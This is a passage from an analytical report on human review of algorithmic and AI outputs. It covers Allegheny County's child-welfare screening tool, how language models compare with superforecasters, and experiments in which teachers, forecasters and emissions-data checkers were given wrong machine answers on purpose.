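The figures for mandatory labels look less impressive as override rates. Staff overrode 43% of the mistaken labels and 34% of all labels, a difference of only nine percentage points. The 34% is also not a false alarm rate in the usual sense, because a worker who overrides a correctly computed label makes no mistake if the call gives her good reason to think the child is safe.

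### Did the workers recognise the errors?

The same three researchers analyzed the data again in a later paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). This time they used a regression that compared reports with the same assessed score and controlled for the type of allegation, the month and the individual worker. According to an appendix, the score shown was exactly right in 22% of 10,946 reports, too low in 53% and too high in 24%.

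Most of these errors were small, and only 10% of cases were off by more than five points. A worker shown a 13 instead of the correct 14 would see no sign of the error, and it would rarely change her decision. The errors with the mandatory label mattered more. The software failed to show it on 1,958 of the 2,849 reports that qualified, and showed it by mistake on just 41.

Those 41 reports are too few to show that workers treated mistaken labels differently from correct ones. Their rate of 57% was only nine points below the rate for all labelled reports, and chance alone could move it by 15 points in either direction in a sample of that size.

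The regression even suggests automation bias for these reports. The odds that staff would investigate them were about 2.4 times as high as for similar reports without the label, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services for the family or a reopened case. Neither result met the study's standard of statistical significance, but together they hint at errors of commission. Workers may have discounted the mistaken labels a little but still followed them more often than the cases warranted.

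The supervisor rule could have produced that pattern even if nobody believed the label. Screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close the report but not to investigate it. A rule that makes one kind of override harder than the other tends to leave more of the errors that the harder override would have corrected. In child protection that may be intentional, since a missed case of abuse can be much worse than a needless visit.

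There is far more data on scores that were too low, but these errors were not random, and Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict their size from other facts about the case. Among reports with the same assessed score, those whose displayed score was too low had about 1.7 times the odds of being investigated. Once investigated, they had about 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case. These families therefore seem to have been in more serious trouble than even the assessed score indicated.

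So the workers chose well, but they may not have noticed any error in the score. Suppose two reports both show a score of 13, but the second should show an 18 because the software missed six earlier reports. In the second case, the caller describes a child left alone for two days, and the worker sends someone to the house because of the call, without considering the score. In the data, she appears to have corrected a faulty score.

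Fogliato and colleagues accept part of this limit. They argue that their comparison can show that workers did not follow scores indiscriminately, but cannot by itself prove automation bias where workers did follow them. They found no sign of errors of omission when scores were too low. This result is useful even if no worker ever identified a wrong score, because a child benefits from the right decision regardless of why the worker made it.

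The measure of a right decision is incomplete, however, because researchers know what happened after an investigation but not what one would have found in the families that staff did not investigate. The missing cases include those in which a worker wrongly accepted a low score.

### Information that does not share the machine's fault

De-Arteaga and colleagues think an important reason for the workers' success was that they could still use the call and the county's records. The software received zeros, but a worker who opened the same family's file could see the correct history. Many workers had also learned to read those files before the tool existed. The researchers do not know whether people hired later, who have always had a score, would do as well.

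The order of the work may also have helped. Cheng and colleagues describe a process in which the caseworker gathers information and recommends a decision before she runs the tool. Her supervisor then reads the report with the score and makes the final decision. If staff followed this order, the score could not have influenced the caseworker's recommendation. A recommendation based on other information would agree less often with faulty scores than with correct ones, even if nobody looked for faults.

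This explanation fits the results for scores that were too low, though the researchers did not test it. No group of workers lost access to the files or saw the score first. The supervisor, who sees everything together, could also show automation bias.

The reviewer needs evidence unaffected by the fault that caused the model's error. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and a reviewer's own evidence is right 80% of the time. If her mistakes are unrelated to the model's, she has evidence against about 80 of the errors. But if 60 of the 100 errors come from a false database entry that she also relies on, she has evidence against only about 32 of the other 40. She has no grounds for objecting to the remaining 68 or so, however careful she is.

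In Allegheny County, the software retrieved the records incorrectly, so workers could catch the error by reading the records directly. If the records had been wrong, the worker would have read the same false history that the software used, and only the call could have contradicted it. The grain importer's analyst faces a similar problem if she checks a language model's port forecast by reading only the news reports that the model used. She can find places where the model misread a report, but a false report will distort the forecast and mislead her too.

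Having good evidence didn't always help the students in Skitka's flight experiment, because they often failed to use it. They could press the buttons without looking at the gauges, whereas hotline workers couldn't do their job without using evidence besides the risk score.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also consider what would have happened if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score. Workers might have spotted the false zeros and reported the fault, or they might have trusted the faulty inputs and stopped opening the files, which were more reliable.

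### Disagreement for other reasons

Later research at the agency found that workers often rejected scores for reasons unrelated to computing errors. Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed staff, and found that they weighed the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes one worker who saw no relevance in a prison term from ten years earlier. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) also found a mismatch between what the tool predicted and what workers were trying to achieve.

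These disagreements reduced a racial disparity in investigations. Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every report with a high score. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis with better data from the county in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The policy would have led to investigations of 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

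That policy would also have meant more investigations overall, which could affect the gap. Fogliato and colleagues held the number of investigations constant and still found a 15-point gap between Black and other children for the tool alone, compared with 9 points for the workers using it. The gap had also been 9 points before the tool was introduced, so the workers prevented the increase that full automation would have caused but left the existing gap roughly unchanged.

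A smaller gap does not prove that the decisions were more accurate. In the original analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the workers, but in the corrected analysis it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a clear conclusion about which was better. They also object to grading workers on foster care placements and repeat reports, since workers are not trying to predict either.

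In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, giving child-protection workers access to a risk score reduced racial disproportion in investigations of low-risk children.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to very high or low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decisions to match it.

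A worker who ignores middling scores avoids their errors but also loses the benefit of the accurate ones. The complaint about old history may be fair, but workers could make it about almost any high score. It would help them catch errors only if they made it more often when the history really was misleading.

### The tool in 2025 and 2026

The county replaced the original version in December 2018, according to its Department of Human Services (Allegheny County DHS, 2019). Cheng and colleagues report that the new version dropped data on welfare benefits and added birth records. De-Arteaga and colleagues had already described the false zeros as fixed, so their results concern a version of the tool that staff no longer use.

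Allegheny County DHS still presents the tool as in use. Its current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as an estimate of the chance that a child will experience harm within two years. In 2019, the department described the score more narrowly and exactly, as a prediction of later foster care placement. A worker who treats the score as a direct measure of danger could give it too much weight even when the software calculates it correctly.

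Critics also object to the tool's treatment of disabled parents. HRDAG (2023), a human-rights data group that examined the tool with the American Civil Liberties Union, warned that some of its inputs could keep families under suspicion permanently. NCCPR (2026), a campaign group opposed to the tool, reported in April that a federal judge had refused to dismiss a disabled couple's lawsuit over the removal of their child. The defendants are people, but the group expects the tool to be scrutinized if the case reaches trial.

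An Associated Press investigation on the Pulitzer Center's website found that families and their lawyers are not allowed to know the scores, so they cannot challenge a wrong one. Yet parents could often tell the county that a record is out of date or belongs to someone else.

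## People forecasting world events with a language model's help

The hotline screeners in Allegheny County could hear callers, which gave them information the software lacked. A person who forecasts elections or ceasefires with a language model's help usually has no such private source. She relies on the same news as the model, reads less of it, and may be the less accurate forecaster. Whether she can improve the model's forecast depends on how accurate each of them is and how often they make the same mistakes.

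### How accurate the models are

*ForecastBench* is an ongoing test in which AI systems estimate the probabilities of future events. About half of its questions come from data series, such as share prices and counts of armed clashes. The rest come from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or estimate their odds. The test compares the systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

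In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of language models on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, and projected that models would catch up in late 2026. By July 2026, the institute thought they probably had. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists several systems whose scores no longer differ from the superforecasters' by a statistically clear margin. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms.

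The systems from xAI and Google DeepMind could well be slightly worse than the superforecasters, even though the comparison found no clear difference. If they really matched the superforecasters, a gap as large as the observed one would turn up about 15% of the time. The human data are also old. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them, which it admits becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving software with a fixed human record. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and has an interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned to collect new human predictions in autumn 2026.

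The questions from prediction platforms raise a further doubt, because entrants receive the current market price with each one and can score well by repeating it. Good Judgment suspects, in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, that some entrants use live prices in place of their own analysis. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post (Dominus, 2026), compared entrants' scores with the prices they had received. By 11 August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and none had beaten the price by more than luck could explain across so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

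Metaculus, another forecasting platform, has found a larger human lead. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of its analyses up to May 2026, covers four quarterly contests between a team of top forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, and a team of the best bots. The Pros won all four, three of them by a statistically clear margin. The last contest was in the second quarter of 2025, so it provides little evidence about newer models. However, the Pros also led the individual bots on the platform's leaderboard in May 2026.

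In the Metaculus tournament of spring 2026, a bot running Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants. Most entrants answered only some of the questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of them, the bot also came 33rd, in the lower half.

The two platforms use different kinds of questions, which may explain part of the disagreement. ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, and a model can do fairly well on the ones based on data series by looking up how often something has happened before. Metaculus writes its own questions and asks for numbers as well as probabilities.

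The grain importer's analyst from the earlier example is probably not a superforecaster. By October 2025, the median forecast of the general public had dropped from second place on ForecastBench to 22nd, behind many models. She should expect a good model's estimates to be better than hers on most questions, so her task as a reviewer is to find the exceptions.

### A deliberately overconfident assistant

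The best-known experiment on forecasting with a chatbot dates from November 2023, when the models were much weaker. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) analysed the forecasts of 991 people who each predicted six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea in December and the dollar-rouble exchange rate.

One group used GPT-4-Turbo, which was told to work like a superforecaster by starting from how similar events had turned out and then adjusting for the case at hand. A second group used the same model, but it was told to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events happen. The control group used an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts. Everyone had to send their assistant at least one message but could then ignore it.

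The researchers also had the careful and overconfident assistants make forecasts on their own. The table shows how far those forecasts were from the outcomes, followed by the average error of the people in each group. The people's errors are scaled so that the six questions can be compared, and lower is better.

| Question | Careful assistant's own forecast | Overconfident assistant's own forecast | Control group | People with careful assistant | People with overconfident assistant |
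|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants arriving by sea | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| New AI papers | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Dollar against rouble | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
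| All six | | | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

People with the careful assistant had 24% less error than the control group, and people with the overconfident one had 28% less. Chance could explain the difference between the two assistants.

The bitcoin question distorts this comparison. It asked about the hash rate, an enormous number that measures the computing power behind the currency, and some participants seem to have confused it with the price of a bitcoin. The median answer from people with the overconfident assistant was 100,000 times higher than the other groups' answers and closer to the truth. Without that question, the careful assistant reduced the error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, a statistically significant difference. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to exclude the question after seeing the data, so this is a reasonable reading of the results but not a planned test.

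People using the overconfident assistant did better than the control group on five of the six questions. If they had recognised it as a bad adviser and ignored it, they should have done about as well as the control group, so its bad advice seems to have influenced their forecasts and, on balance, improved them. Even a figure that is 46% too high helps someone who has no idea how many airliners are in operation. The exception was the rouble question, on which the assistant's users did slightly worse than the control group, though the difference could be due to chance. The assistant's forecast for that question was 70% too high, which anyone could have noticed by looking up that day's exchange rate.

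The overconfident assistant did more harm to the group's combined forecast. With the bitcoin question excluded, the median forecasts of its users had an average error of 0.28, compared with 0.15 in the control group and 0.11 with the careful assistant. This is likely because the assistant prevented wild guesses, which have little effect on a median, but pulled many people towards the same wrong figure, which shifts it.

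The experiment did not measure how often people caught the assistant's errors. Everyone had a different conversation, and the researchers scored the final answers without checking who had been given a particular wrong figure and rejected it. They also had no group without a chatbot, and they accept that an assistant might leave people worse off than having none. They did not score people's answers and the careful assistant's own answers on a common scale. A company would need that comparison to decide whether an analyst should revise the model's forecasts at all.

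### People alone, models alone and both together

Ming (2026) did make that comparison in a small pilot in Berkeley, California, reported in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*. Ming put 78 people into teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI, and the other fourteen each had one language model: GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro or one of two small open models. Each team got ten questions from a pool of thirty on Polymarket, where people bet real money on events in politics and business. Team members discussed the questions, but each entered their own probabilities.

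Ming multiplied the Brier scores by 100, so someone who always answers 50% scores 25. After the event, Ming sorted the people with AI into three groups by how they had worked.

| Forecasters | Number of people | Scaled Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Models alone, average of four | | 5.5 |
| People who adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the model to check a prior guess | 9 | 31.7 |
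| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| Polymarket's own price | | 3.5 |

People who used the model to check a prior guess would have scored better by answering 50% every time. Ming describes them as using the model to confirm what they already thought. This use resembles what many organisations mean by human review, so the result would be alarming if it held up. However, it comes from nine people, with a 95% interval from 20.6 to 42.7. Because people worked in teams on the same questions, the nine may amount to as few as three independent cases.

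The error of 3.8 also comes from only nine people. It is larger than the market's 3.5, although Ming writes that they matched or exceeded the market. The interval runs from 3.5 to 4.1, so they may have tied with it. Anyone who looked up the price on Polymarket would also have scored about 3.5, and the pilot did not set when people made their forecasts relative to movements in the price.

Ming did not assign the working styles, so the pilot can't show that reasoning back and forth makes people more accurate. The nine people who worked this way scored far higher than the other AI users on tests of intellectual humility, curiosity and taking other people's perspectives, so they might have forecast well with any method. Ming calls the comparison between styles descriptive and plans a larger study that would assign styles where possible.

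Two oddities are further reasons for caution. Ming dropped one participant, leaving 77, because that person's Brier score was negative, which is impossible and must reflect an error in recording or computing it. Also, people labeled as adopting the model's answer should have scored about as well as the model, but they scored 10.4, worse than the 7.1 of the weakest of the four models. Perhaps they asked the model differently and got worse answers, or copied its answers less faithfully than the label implies.

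Pooling everyone who had AI avoids the sorting problem. Weighting the three groups by size gives the 42 people an average of about 13.6, which is slightly better than the 14.7 of people without AI but far worse than the 5.5 of the models alone. On average, these people benefited very little from having access to forecasts much better than their own.

In a side experiment, Ming gave another 30 people a small model retrained to ask questions and withhold answers. Of these, 30% reasoned back and forth with the model, compared with 21% in the main group, and those who did scored 4.2. But that is again nine people, and the difference could easily be luck. Those who would otherwise have copied the model scored 14.9, about the same as people with no AI. Participants also disliked the model, rating it about 1 or 2 out of 10. Withholding answers may encourage some people to think, but it deprives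 everyone else of a good forecast.

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, also found no gain from combining people with machines. They compared predictions of which of thirty American technology projects, then raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, would raise more. Language models compared every pair of projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons in all. The human forecasters were 346 managers, who also compared projects in pairs, and three investors with business degrees, who ranked the full list without using any technology.

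The human rankings had correlations of 0.04 to 0.45 with the true order, where 1 is a perfect match. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74 and put about 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with roughly 60% for the best human. Csaszar and colleagues also tried combining several forecasters and combining people with AI, but none of these combinations beat the best single model.

The best single model is a demanding standard, since nobody knew which one it would be until the projects had closed. A company choosing in advance might pick a weaker model, so a combination could still be the safer choice. Thirty projects is also a small sample. Still, the managers had only the same project descriptions as the models, so they could improve on the models' forecasts only by reading those descriptions better.

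### How far people move towards advice

After seeing advice, people usually settle on an answer between it and their first guess. Researchers call the fraction of the distance they move toward the advice its *weight*. If an analyst first forecasts 400 ships, sees advice of 600 and settles on 530, she has moved 65% of the way, so the weight is 0.65.

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) estimated such weights for 69 people in an online game. The players acted as city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. They made a first forecast, received a number as advice and then gave a final forecast. They gave the advice a weight of 0.65 when its label named the city's own AI system, and 0.55 when it named either a personal AI assistant or a human expert.

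The 95% intervals overlap widely, for example 0.42 to 0.79 for the city's system and 0.37 to 0.71 for the expert. A second way of computing the weights reverses the order, with 0.38 for the city's system, 0.41 for the personal assistant and 0.44 for the expert. So the game provides no good evidence that people prefer advice from a machine or from a person. The researchers also set all the advice in advance, and none of it came from an AI or an expert, so the weights measure how people reacted to the label on the advice.

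When players saw advice from both AI systems, they still gave their own first guess a weight of about 0.35. On average, their final forecasts were more accurate than their first ones. But neither an average weight nor an override rate measures whether someone distinguishes sound advice from wrong advice.

Some rounds tested whether players would make an effort to get a second opinion. To see the personal assistant's advice, they had to type a code within a few seconds. They obtained it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and 25% with a ten-character code. Some tried but ran out of time, and 20 of the 69 players never saw the advice in these rounds. The tasks also changed with the codes, so code length may not fully explain the difference. Checking a source such as a port authority's notices takes much more work than typing ten characters.

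Liu and Sinchaisri also examined what a company could do if it expects its staff to consult an inaccurate chatbot. In theory, the company can distort its own advice in the opposite direction so that the two errors cancel. If the right answer is 500 and the chatbot will answer 600, the company's system answers 400. In the game, this lowered the average error from 30.3 to 24.9, but the interval for the difference included zero. The researchers also needed to know the true outcome to construct the distorted advice, which they couldn't do in a real forecast.

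### When a human view improves a machine forecast

Suppose an organisation combines the two forecasts using a fixed weight w for the human's and 1 − w for the machine's. Assume that both forecasts are unbiased, meaning their errors average zero. Let s_A be the spread (standard deviation) of the machine's errors and s_H that of the human's. The spread is roughly the typical size of an error. Let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 1 if the errors are always in the same direction and proportional, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if one forecast tends to be too high when the other is too low.

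The error of the mixture is (1 − w) times the machine's error plus w times the human's. Squaring this and averaging over many forecasts gives the mean squared error:

(1 − w)²·s_A² + w²·s_H² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s_A·s_H

At w = 0, this is just s_A², the machine's own result. For a very small w, the terms with w² hardly matter, and the change from s_A² is approximately

2w·s_A·(r·s_H − s_A)

The first part of the bracket is the human error that overlaps with the machine's, and the second is the machine error that the mixture leaves out. The mixture is better only if the bracket is negative, which means that

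r < s_A/s_H

If a small move towards the human view makes the forecast worse, so does a larger one, because the squared error curves upwards as w grows. If a small move helps, the best weight is

w = (s_A² − r·s_A·s_H) / (s_A² + s_H² − 2r·s_A·s_H)

If a machine's forecasts have an error spread of 0.20, or 20 percentage points, and a person's have a spread of 0.30, the threshold correlation is 0.20/0.30, or about 0.67. If their errors correlate at 0.8, giving the person's forecast any weight makes the combined forecast worse than the machine's alone. A weight of only 0.1 raises the spread from 0.20 to about 0.205.

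If the correlation is 0.3, the best human weight is 0.022/0.094, or about 0.23, and the spread falls modestly to 0.187. A simple average of the two would have a spread of 0.204, slightly worse than the machine alone. People who kept a weight of 0.45 on their own view, as Liu and Sinchaisri's players did when they had a personal assistant, would have a spread of 0.198 and gain almost nothing.

So a person can be clearly less accurate than the model and still improve its forecasts, as long as her errors are different enough from the model's and her forecast gets little enough weight. If the two are equally accurate, the threshold is 1, the best weight is one half, and any difference in their errors helps. If models have become as accurate as superforecasters, those forecasters still have a lot to contribute. The argument for including an ordinary employee's forecast gets weaker as the model's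 accuracy advantage over her grows.

The formula gives the grain analyst's view the same weight on every question, but a reviewer can vary that weight. The analyst could leave most port forecasts alone and change the one where a strike notice arrived after the model's last search. Because the model lacked that information, her weight on that question could reasonably be close to 1. An organisation could also respond to a large disagreement by calling in a second person instead of averaging.

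### Errors that people and models share

Asking a second model for its opinion may add little. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 Metaculus questions whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, even though different companies built them. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes.

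Averaging three equally accurate, unbiased forecasts reduces the mean squared error by 67% if their errors are uncorrelated, but by only about 15% if the errors correlate at 0.77. An analyst who gets similar answers about a port from three chatbots therefore has less confirmation than she probably thinks.

The 0.77 correlation between the models' errors probably overstates how far they share mistakes. Spiro measured each error as the stated probability minus the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose an event has a true chance of 30% and two forecasters both say 30%. Both have an error of −0.7 if it happens and 0.3 if it doesn't. Their errors match perfectly although neither made a mistake. Chance in the outcomes produces some of the correlation between the models in the same way.

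The blending condition still works with errors measured this way, as long as the spreads and the correlation all come from the same measure. The square root of the Brier score then replaces the spread. Ming's averages were 5.5 for the models and 14.7 for people without AI, so the correlation threshold is √(5.5/14.7), or about 0.61. Ming did not report the correlation between the models' errors and the people's, so we can't tell whether mixing their forecasts would have helped.

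Spiro's 0.77 also comes from comparing models with other models. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) measured the correlation between people's errors and a language model's. It was 0.96 on ForecastBench questions and 0.22 for predictions of the results of 43 survey experiments.

The first figure would mean that adding a less accurate human view has almost no benefit, but it comes from strange data. The human forecasts have a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice what always answering 50% would give, and the model's error is almost as high, at 0.451. Superforecasters on the same benchmark score about 0.08. Errors that large suggest the data were coded or matched incorrectly, which could also have created the correlation. The 0.22 is more believable, although predicting a survey result is quite different from predicting a port closure.

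Byun and Wilder also tried to make the model err differently from people. They told it to reason against the obvious answer, to look for what others might have missed or to correct likely human mistakes. The contrarian instruction worked best, reducing the correlation from 0.96 to 0.50 on ForecastBench and from 0.22 to −0.34 on the survey experiments. The survey result was the only negative correlation, and even there, combining the model's forecasts with the human ones was barely better than recalibrating the human forecasts alone, because the model was much less accurate than the people.

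Their theory instead considers a person deciding whether to use an AI's forecasts at all. If she knows exactly how its errors relate to hers, almost any new information in its forecasts is useful. If she is unsure how good it is, she can be certain of gaining only when its errors and hers are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, or when her own forecasts are noisy enough to outweigh the overlap in errors. An organisation that replaces its model every few months is usually unsure how good the current one is, because its records describe the previous model.

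People who consult language models may also begin to make the models' mistakes. Spiro tested this on 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts did move towards what the models would have predicted, but those predictions tended to be in the direction of the correct answer, and the crowd was moving that way anyway. After allowing for this, Spiro found no clear influence. However, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Spiro estimated, and the later forecasts were made a few months after the launch, when far fewer people used chatbots. The study therefore can't show whether language models influence forecasters today.

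To estimate the correlation for its own staff, an organisation would have to record each analyst's forecast before she sees the model's, keep both forecasts and wait for many outcomes. With 50 outcomes and a measured correlation of 0.5, the true value could lie anywhere from roughly 0.26 to 0.68. For the analyst with a spread of 0.30 and a machine with 0.20, listening to her would clearly improve the forecast at the low end of that range and make it slightly worse at the high end.

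## Teachers, doctors and document checkers given deliberately wrong machine answers

An organisation may have to wait years for outcomes before it learns whether its analysts improve a model's forecasts. Experimenters can learn much faster how people handle bad output by choosing tasks with known answers and planting errors in the output. They have done this with teachers, doctors and people who check figures in company reports.

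### How planted errors reveal a catch rate

Now suppose her manager alters another 20 figures before she starts, and she marks 14 of them, or 70%. If the model's own errors are just as hard to spot, the 35 she found are about 70% of the total, so the model made about 50 errors and she missed about 15. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%, which would leave between 6 and 38 errors. The manager can find her false alarm rate by counting how often she objects to figures that he has verified.

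The calculation fails if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones. Planting also makes errors more common, and a reviewer who keeps finding them may be more alert than usual. A reviewer may therefore catch a larger share of errors in an experiment than at work.

### Greek teachers and a wrong mark

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10. Each teacher saw one exercise in her own subject, with five answers and a list of which were right. In the harsh version, four answers were right and the fair mark was 8, while in the lenient version one was right and the fair mark was 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI system had.

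Each teacher then entered her own mark. The table shows the average distance between the teachers' marks and the fair mark. That distance was three points for a teacher who kept the 5 and zero for one who corrected it fully.

| Mark under review | Label: colleague | Label: AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 when 8 was fair) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 when 2 was fair) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the mark was too harsh, the AI label widened the gap by an estimated 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for differences between teachers and between counties. The raw averages differ by only 0.20 points, or about 14%. The 95% interval for the adjusted estimate runs from 0.10 to 0.50 points, so the effect could be quite small or more than a third of the gap.

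When the mark was too lenient, the AI label made no statistically clear difference. This estimate was less precise than the one for harsh marks, and its interval includes an effect just as large. However, a combined analysis found that the label mattered more for harsh marks than for lenient ones.

Most of the error that teachers left in place looks like anchoring on the harsh mark of 5, and the AI label added only 0.2 or 0.3 points. Teachers who thought a colleague had given that mark still ended up 1.38 points from the fair one, nearly half of the original three-point error.

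The largest gaps came with lenient marks, perhaps partly because teachers were being kind. A teacher can see that only one answer is right and still not want to give a child 2 out of 10. In their comments, teachers mentioned illness, learning difficulties and trouble at home as reasons to depart from a strict count. A teacher could also notice an error and correct only part of it, for example by raising a 5 to a 7 when the correct mark was 8. The experiment therefore doesn't provide a catch rate, even though its errors were planted.

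The AI label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It had no clear effect among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science teachers or those less at ease with technology. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou worries that those who promote AI in schools may be the least likely to catch its errors. The evidence for this is thin, because a clear effect in one group and an unclear one in another does not establish that the groups differ. Goulas and colleagues also advise caution because some of the intervals overlap.

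Megalokonomou explains the result for harsh marks by saying that "when it's being strict, people read that as competence." The researchers asked teachers to rate whoever had given the mark, and estimate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the AI label's effect. But teachers gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so the ratings may partly justify a choice they had already made. Teachers also rated the AI's ability below the colleague's for both harsh and lenient marks, so it is hard to see how perceived ability could explain why they deferred more to the AI.

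These teachers leaned against letting AI grade, with an average willingness of −1.0 on a scale from −5 to 5. Their task was also unusually easy, because the list of right and wrong answers reduced it to counting. Without such a list, teachers might rely more on the suggested mark, or they might have to read the work properly and form their own view.

### Catch rates for three kinds of error

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran the experiment with 2,784 people that the *International AI Safety Report* cites. The participants, all US residents recruited online, looked at tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table appeared below a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted for a particular year and *scope*. Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 those from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 those from the rest of its supply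 chain. Participants either accepted the figure or marked it as wrong.

Beck and colleagues wrote all the figures themselves and modelled the errors on ones that language models make. Each participant checked ten tables. Only the last seven were scored, of which four had a wrong figure and three had a correct one. This section's table lists the results alongside similar faults in the port forecast from earlier sections.

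| Figure under review | Share of participants who judged it correctly | A similar case in the port forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong: altered digits | 82% | A mistyped strike date |
| Wrong: taken from another year or scope | About 77% | Last year's shipping schedule |
| Wrong: breaks the rules for what counts | 31% | A strike vote counted as a strike |
| Correct, but only under a rule that few knew | 21% | A sound step that looks like a mistake |

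Participants could catch the first two kinds of error just by comparing the figure with the table. To catch the third, they had to understand the rules, although a summary appeared at the bottom of every screen. They caught fewer than a third of these errors, when they would have caught about half by guessing at random.

The last row makes it hard to blame automation bias for the missed errors. It comes from a single table, in which the correct figure depended on a distinction between two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and 79% of participants rejected that figure. This suggests that they lacked the knowledge to judge it rather than that they simply deferred to the machine. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so nobody can tell how many of those errors participants would have made anyway.

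A rough estimate from the reported figures suggests that such reviewers would repair more than they spoil only if more than about a third of the machine's figures were wrong. This assumes that each row for a wrong figure describes one of the four planted errors, except the second row, which describes two. The average catch rate is then about 67%, and since overall accuracy was also about 67%, the false alarm rate is about 33%. Leaving out the table that nearly everyone misjudged cuts the false alarm rate to about 10% and the break-even error rate to about 12%. In either case, the output of an extraction tool that is right 95% of the time would be more accurate without these reviewers, unless someone checked their objections.

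### Effort, attitudes and pay

Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. According to the abstract of the journal version, by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), they marked fewer figures as wrong than the others did and missed more of the errors. But the requirement also reduced false alarms, and in the preprint, overall accuracy was 68% with it and 66% without it. Accuracy did not differ in a regression that adjusts for participants' characteristics.

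So the duty to supply a correction made people more reluctant to object, both to wrong figures and to correct ones. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so a one-point drop in the catch rate lowered accuracy more than a one-point drop in the false alarm rate raised it. For accuracy to hold steady, the false alarm rate must have fallen by about a third more than the catch rate did. If both rates fell by the same amounts in a job where errors are rare, the duty would help accuracy more than it did here. An organisation that fears a few very damaging errors might still want to make objecting as easy as possible.

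A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with a less favourable view of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, and attitudes predicted performance better than age or sex did. Participants aged 35 and over also missed fewer errors than younger ones, which fits the tentative result for Greek teachers.

But the test favoured the sceptics because most of the scored figures were wrong, and they also rejected more of the correct figures. Suppose a sceptic catches 75% of errors and objects to 40% of correct figures, while an enthusiast catches 65% and objects to 30%. At the experiment's error rate, the sceptic would be right 68.6% of the time and the enthusiast 67.1%. If only 5% of the figures were wrong, the sceptic would be right 60.8% of the time and the enthusiast 69.8%. Using sceptics to check a good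 model may therefore catch more errors but produce a worse set of figures overall.

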